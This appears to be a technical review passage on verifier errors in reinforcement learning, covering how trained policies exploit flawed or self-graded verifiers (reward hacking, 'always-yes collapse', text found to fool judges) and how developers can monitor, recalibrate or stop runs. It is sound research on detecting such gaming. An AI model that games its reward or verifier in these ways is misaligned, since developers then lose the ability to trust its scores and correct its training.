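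The average reward can hide a decline in the verifier's ability to catch wrong answers. Suppose the policy's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% while the share of wrong answers the verifier rejects falls from 68% to 17%. Wrong answers that pass make up 0.50 × 0.32 = 16% of all responses at first and 0.20 × 0.83 = 17% later. If the verifier always accepts 95% of correct answers, the average reward exceeds the accuracy by about 0.13 both times. But the difference in acceptance rate between right and wrong answers has dropped from 0.63 to 0.12, so the reward now carries little information about correctness.

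A developer has to track the scores of wrong answers separately from those of correct answers, and also track how well the verifier ranks answers to the same question. Recalibrating the verifier won't fix poor ranking, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

### Errors the policy can reproduce

Verifier errors are most dangerous when the policy can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on a feature of the response, such as its format or a particular word. If the policy can produce that feature often enough, it can earn reward without solving the problem.

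Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%. In another study, flipping 10% of individual rewards did more harm than flipping up to 15% of whole groups.

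A systematic error can also be fairly harmless if the policy doesn't learn to trigger it. In one experiment, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed held-out test accuracy by only 0.2. The amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps. So a steady gap between reward and accuracy is much less worrying than a widening one.

When the policy can reproduce a verifier's error, training may plateau or collapse. In controlled experiments, the damage depended on how large an advantage the triggering feature gave and how often the starting policy already produced it. With one pass-or-fail judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, and most of those settled within about 170 steps on outputs that contained no solution. Other verifiers began to diverge from true performance later, a checker for logic problems at about step 250 and a fine-tuned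 model judge at about step 450.

Such errors can compound during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines p as the share of responses that a verifier accepts and q as the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the policy's accuracy is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The average reward rises by 20 points, but accuracy falls from 42% to 40%. As q rises, a larger share of each update also comes from wrong responses, which tends to raise q further.

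Moya and colleagues produced an extreme case with a small language model that had to replace each digit in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the rest was wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses, so it could already exploit the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

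The clearest sign of exploitation is a rising reward with flat or falling accuracy. Checklist rewards allow a more sensitive measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes only the checklist items that the training verifier has newly begun to credit and uses a panel of stronger models to judge what share of those credits are wrong. On medical questions with a weak verifier, the share of wrong credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies of three different sizes. There was no such trend with a strong verifier. The policy trained on the weak verifier peaked at step 200, while the one trained on the strong verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint.

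### When the policy grades itself

If the policy is also the verifier, it can raise its reward without changing its answers by judging them more leniently. Dash and colleagues tested this in Soft-SVeRL, a version of their checklist method in which one model both writes and judges the responses. Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge ends up approving nearly every checklist item in every response.

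They give two causes. The model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of response it writes easily, so it overlooks its typical mistakes. And each update changes both the writer and the judge, so training can increase the reward by changing either one. Another of their experiments suggests that the second cause is what makes a poor judge collapse. When a frozen copy of the starting model did the judging, the policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps, neither better nor worse than at the start.

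Soft-SVeRL counters the drift in three ways:

1. The model judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
2. The model also trains as a judge. Some of the examples come with known labels, and others are its own recent responses. An item from a recent response counts as met if at least 75% of the votes were "yes" and as unmet if at most 37.5% were. The program leaves out the rest.
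3. A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on items from responses that did not pass the whole checklist.

The penalty discourages correct "yes" answers along with wrong ones. For the book list without authors, it would discourage "yes" even on the four requirements that the response meets. That may be why a large penalty did worse than a small one. With labelled examples and three votes per item, the policy reached 74.8% with a penalty weight of 0.5 and 75.6% with 0.1. Adding recent responses raised this to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%.

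These gains are modest, given a sampling error of nearly 2 points for each score. The runs with safeguards lasted only 100 steps, so it's unclear whether the safeguards would still work at step 400. With a separate 20-billion-parameter judge, the same starting model reached 82.4% in 200 steps.

Rewarding agreement among the policy's own answers carries a similar risk. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which the majority answer served as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

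If the judge changes during training, the developer should also keep a fixed set of labelled responses and have the judge rescore them at intervals. If the scores of the wrong responses rise, the judge has become more lenient. A frozen judge would give the same scores every time, so checking it requires new responses.

### Are graded scores harder to exploit?

A graded score can lead a policy towards an exploit gradually, because each small step in the wrong direction earns slightly more reward. Pass-or-fail checking removes these small increases, but a bad response gets the full reward as soon as it crosses the cutoff, and all responses on the same side of the cutoff get the same reward.

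Direct evidence is scarce. Lee and colleagues' safety experiment comes closest to a fair test. Rounding the judge's probability made confident misses more common, but the experiment had only two rounded runs and did not concern correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy exploited a judge that writes out its assessment but not one that outputs a classification directly. The judges were different models with different training, so the grading method may not explain the result.

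Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, offer indirect evidence from a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. The policy has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and name the features of the request that decided it. The program works out which features really mattered. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact reward and on several flawed ones:

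| Training reward | Flaw | True reward, before → after | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.73 → 0.84 and 0.91 | Explanations improved |
| Graded, checks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.73 → 0.67 and 0.64 | The policy named more and more features |
| Pass or fail, checks only the stated decision | Ignores the explanation | 0.73 → 0.71 | Every response passed, so 137 of 150 steps taught nothing |
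| Language model judge | Small ranking errors | 0.73 → 0.87 | Explanations improved |

Where a table cell has two figures, they are from two runs. The policy exploited a graded reward and learned almost nothing from a pass-or-fail one, so neither format was safe in itself. The two flawed rewards also measure different things, so the pass-or-fail reward is not a rounded version of the graded one. The results depended on whether the verifier ranked responses correctly and whether its errors favoured something the policy could easily do. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with other software and models, the graded reward did harm in all ten runs, though much less than in the original runs.

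A stronger argument for graded scores is that they make some problems easier to see. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each pass-or-fail verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.5 and one response's hidden score falls from 0.55 to 0.525 while another's falls from 0.95 to 0.725, both still pass. With a third grade for scores above 0.8, the second response would drop a grade.

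Cole applied changes of this kind to a seven-criterion judge's scores on two sets of mathematics and science problems. None of the 14 changes altered the pass-or-fail results, but all of them showed up with three grades. An idealised statistical test on 1,024 responses would detect a 1.5-fold stretch at least 96.5% of the time. However, Cole constructed these changes, and searches of ordinary responses found no exploit that stayed completely hidden.

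No grading scale, however fine, can distinguish a change in style from real improvement if both raise the scores on every criterion in the same way. In one constructed case, two policies with identical grades differed by 18 points in estimated accuracy.

### What to measure

The logs of a training run can't show whether the verifier is accepting wrong responses. Moya and colleagues prove this for pass-or-fail rewards by comparing a case where every accepted response is correct with one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the updates and logs are identical, and no alarm based on them can distinguish the two. The argument also applies to graded scores, because correctness affects training only through the score. Monitoring therefore needs correctness labels from a source other than the verifier.

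If every training problem has a reference answer, labels cost almost nothing. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked all 25,600 responses in each main run against the answer key, but gave the result no weight in the reward. Without a key, a developer can label a sample:

1. Every 20 steps or so, choose 25 prompts at random and label all eight responses to each.
2. Log the average score minus the accuracy, the ECE and the Brier score.
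3. Compute the AUROC within each group that has both right and wrong responses.
4. Log the average score and its correlation with length, separately for right and wrong responses.
5. Label some of the highest-scoring responses as well, leave them out of the averages, and look for anything that the wrong ones have in common.

Checking every 20 steps leaves time to react. In a study that planted eight biases in judges, policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. Over 100 steps, the random samples require 1,000 labels, or about 4% of the responses in a run like Agnihotri and Kapoor's.

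For n independent responses, the standard error of the average score minus the accuracy is

√((Brier score − gap²) / n)

With a Brier score of 0.077, a gap of −0.05 between mean confidence and accuracy, and 200 labels, the standard error of the gap is about 0.02. A move from −0.05 to +0.05 would be clear, but a move of 0.02 could be noise. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because responses to the same prompt tend to share errors. The ECE is less reliable with this many labels, since even a perfectly calibrated verifier could show about 0.07. It is better to combine several checks before interpreting it. The same applies to ranking within groups, which can only be measured in groups that contain both right and wrong responses, perhaps 11 of the 25.

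Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs give an idea of what to expect:

| Measure | Decision model, all problems | Token-probability judge, all problems | Decision model, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score minus accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 | +0.11 |
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.11 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 | – |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Only right answer in a group ranked first | 59.3% | 52.3% | – |
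| Correlation of reward with length, wrong answers | – | – | −0.48 |

The first column shows a healthy run. The gap stayed almost constant for all 100 steps and the average score never exceeded the policy's accuracy, even though the calibration was fitted to answers from four other models. In groups with one right answer and seven wrong ones, the decision model gave the right answer the highest score 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random scores. Accuracy on separate test problems also rose, which is evidence that the policy wasn't exploiting the judge.

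The run was short, however, and covered only mathematics. Several of the failures that Gupta and Joshi describe began after step 100. Agnihotri and Kapoor also report ECE and ranking for the run as a whole, so the ranking could have got worse towards the end even though the gap stayed steady. Each judge scored the responses of the policy it was training, so the first two columns are based on different responses.

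Responses grew longer in the healthy run, but also with the answer key, so growing length alone is weak evidence of an exploit. A better warning sign is a positive correlation between score and length among wrong answers. On the hard problems this correlation was clearly negative, so padding a wrong answer was unlikely to raise its score. A developer who tracks only length can also miss an exploit. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the explanations became shorter while the number of features they named rose from about 5 or 6 to 8. Developers should therefore log whatever the verifier is known to ignore.

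Some checks need no labels. *No Free Checker* recommends scoring responses a second time with a panel of verifiers that the policy has never trained against. Another option is to rephrase the responses and score them again. In one study of a process reward model, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared after rephrasing, so much of it had come from wording. These checks can reveal a problem, but they can't replace labels, because language models share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

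### When to recalibrate, return to the answer key or stop

No study has established thresholds for these decisions, and the size of the gap is a poor guide by itself. Arunkumar and colleagues trained one policy with a verifier that lacked one of the access rules, and another with a verifier that made random errors in reading the explanations. The first verifier scored responses 0.31 to 0.38 too low but still ranked explanations nearly correctly, and its policy improved about as much as with the exact reward. The second scored responses only about 0.16 too low but ranked explanations less accurately, and its policy ended up worse than it started.

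Recalibration is enough when the gap has changed but the ranking within groups hasn't. The developer can refit the Platt parameters on about 100 new labels of the current policy's outputs. Each refit changes the scale of the reward, so average rewards before and after a refit aren't comparable.

If the ranking has worsened, or wrong answers score higher at each check, the developer should go back to the answer key for the problems that have one. This applies especially to hard problems, where Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge did worse than the key, although not by a significant margin. Using the key only occasionally may not be enough once the policy has found an exploit. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, using a trusted checker on every tenth step meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then,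 the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the verifier.

Labels can also correct the training directly. Moya and colleagues checked some of the accepted responses and added an update that made the wrong ones less likely, designed not to slow the growth in acceptance. In their digit task, checking a quarter of the accepted responses raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 95.2%, and checking all of them raised it to 97.2%. The errors in that task were all of one simple kind, so checking a quarter may not be enough in other tasks.

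The run should stop if labelled accuracy falls while the average reward rises, or if the highest-scoring wrong responses share a feature that is becoming more common. Recalibrating the verifier's scores would still leave responses that exploit it ranked above those that don't. The developer should return to a checkpoint from before accuracy and reward diverged and repair the verifier before continuing.

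A verifier still needs monitoring after it has been repaired. In one study, researchers searched a judge's own output distribution for short pieces of text that made it accept wrong responses, then retrained the judge on what they found. This cut the average number of wrongly accepted responses per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses seen earlier. But a new search found other text that still fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.
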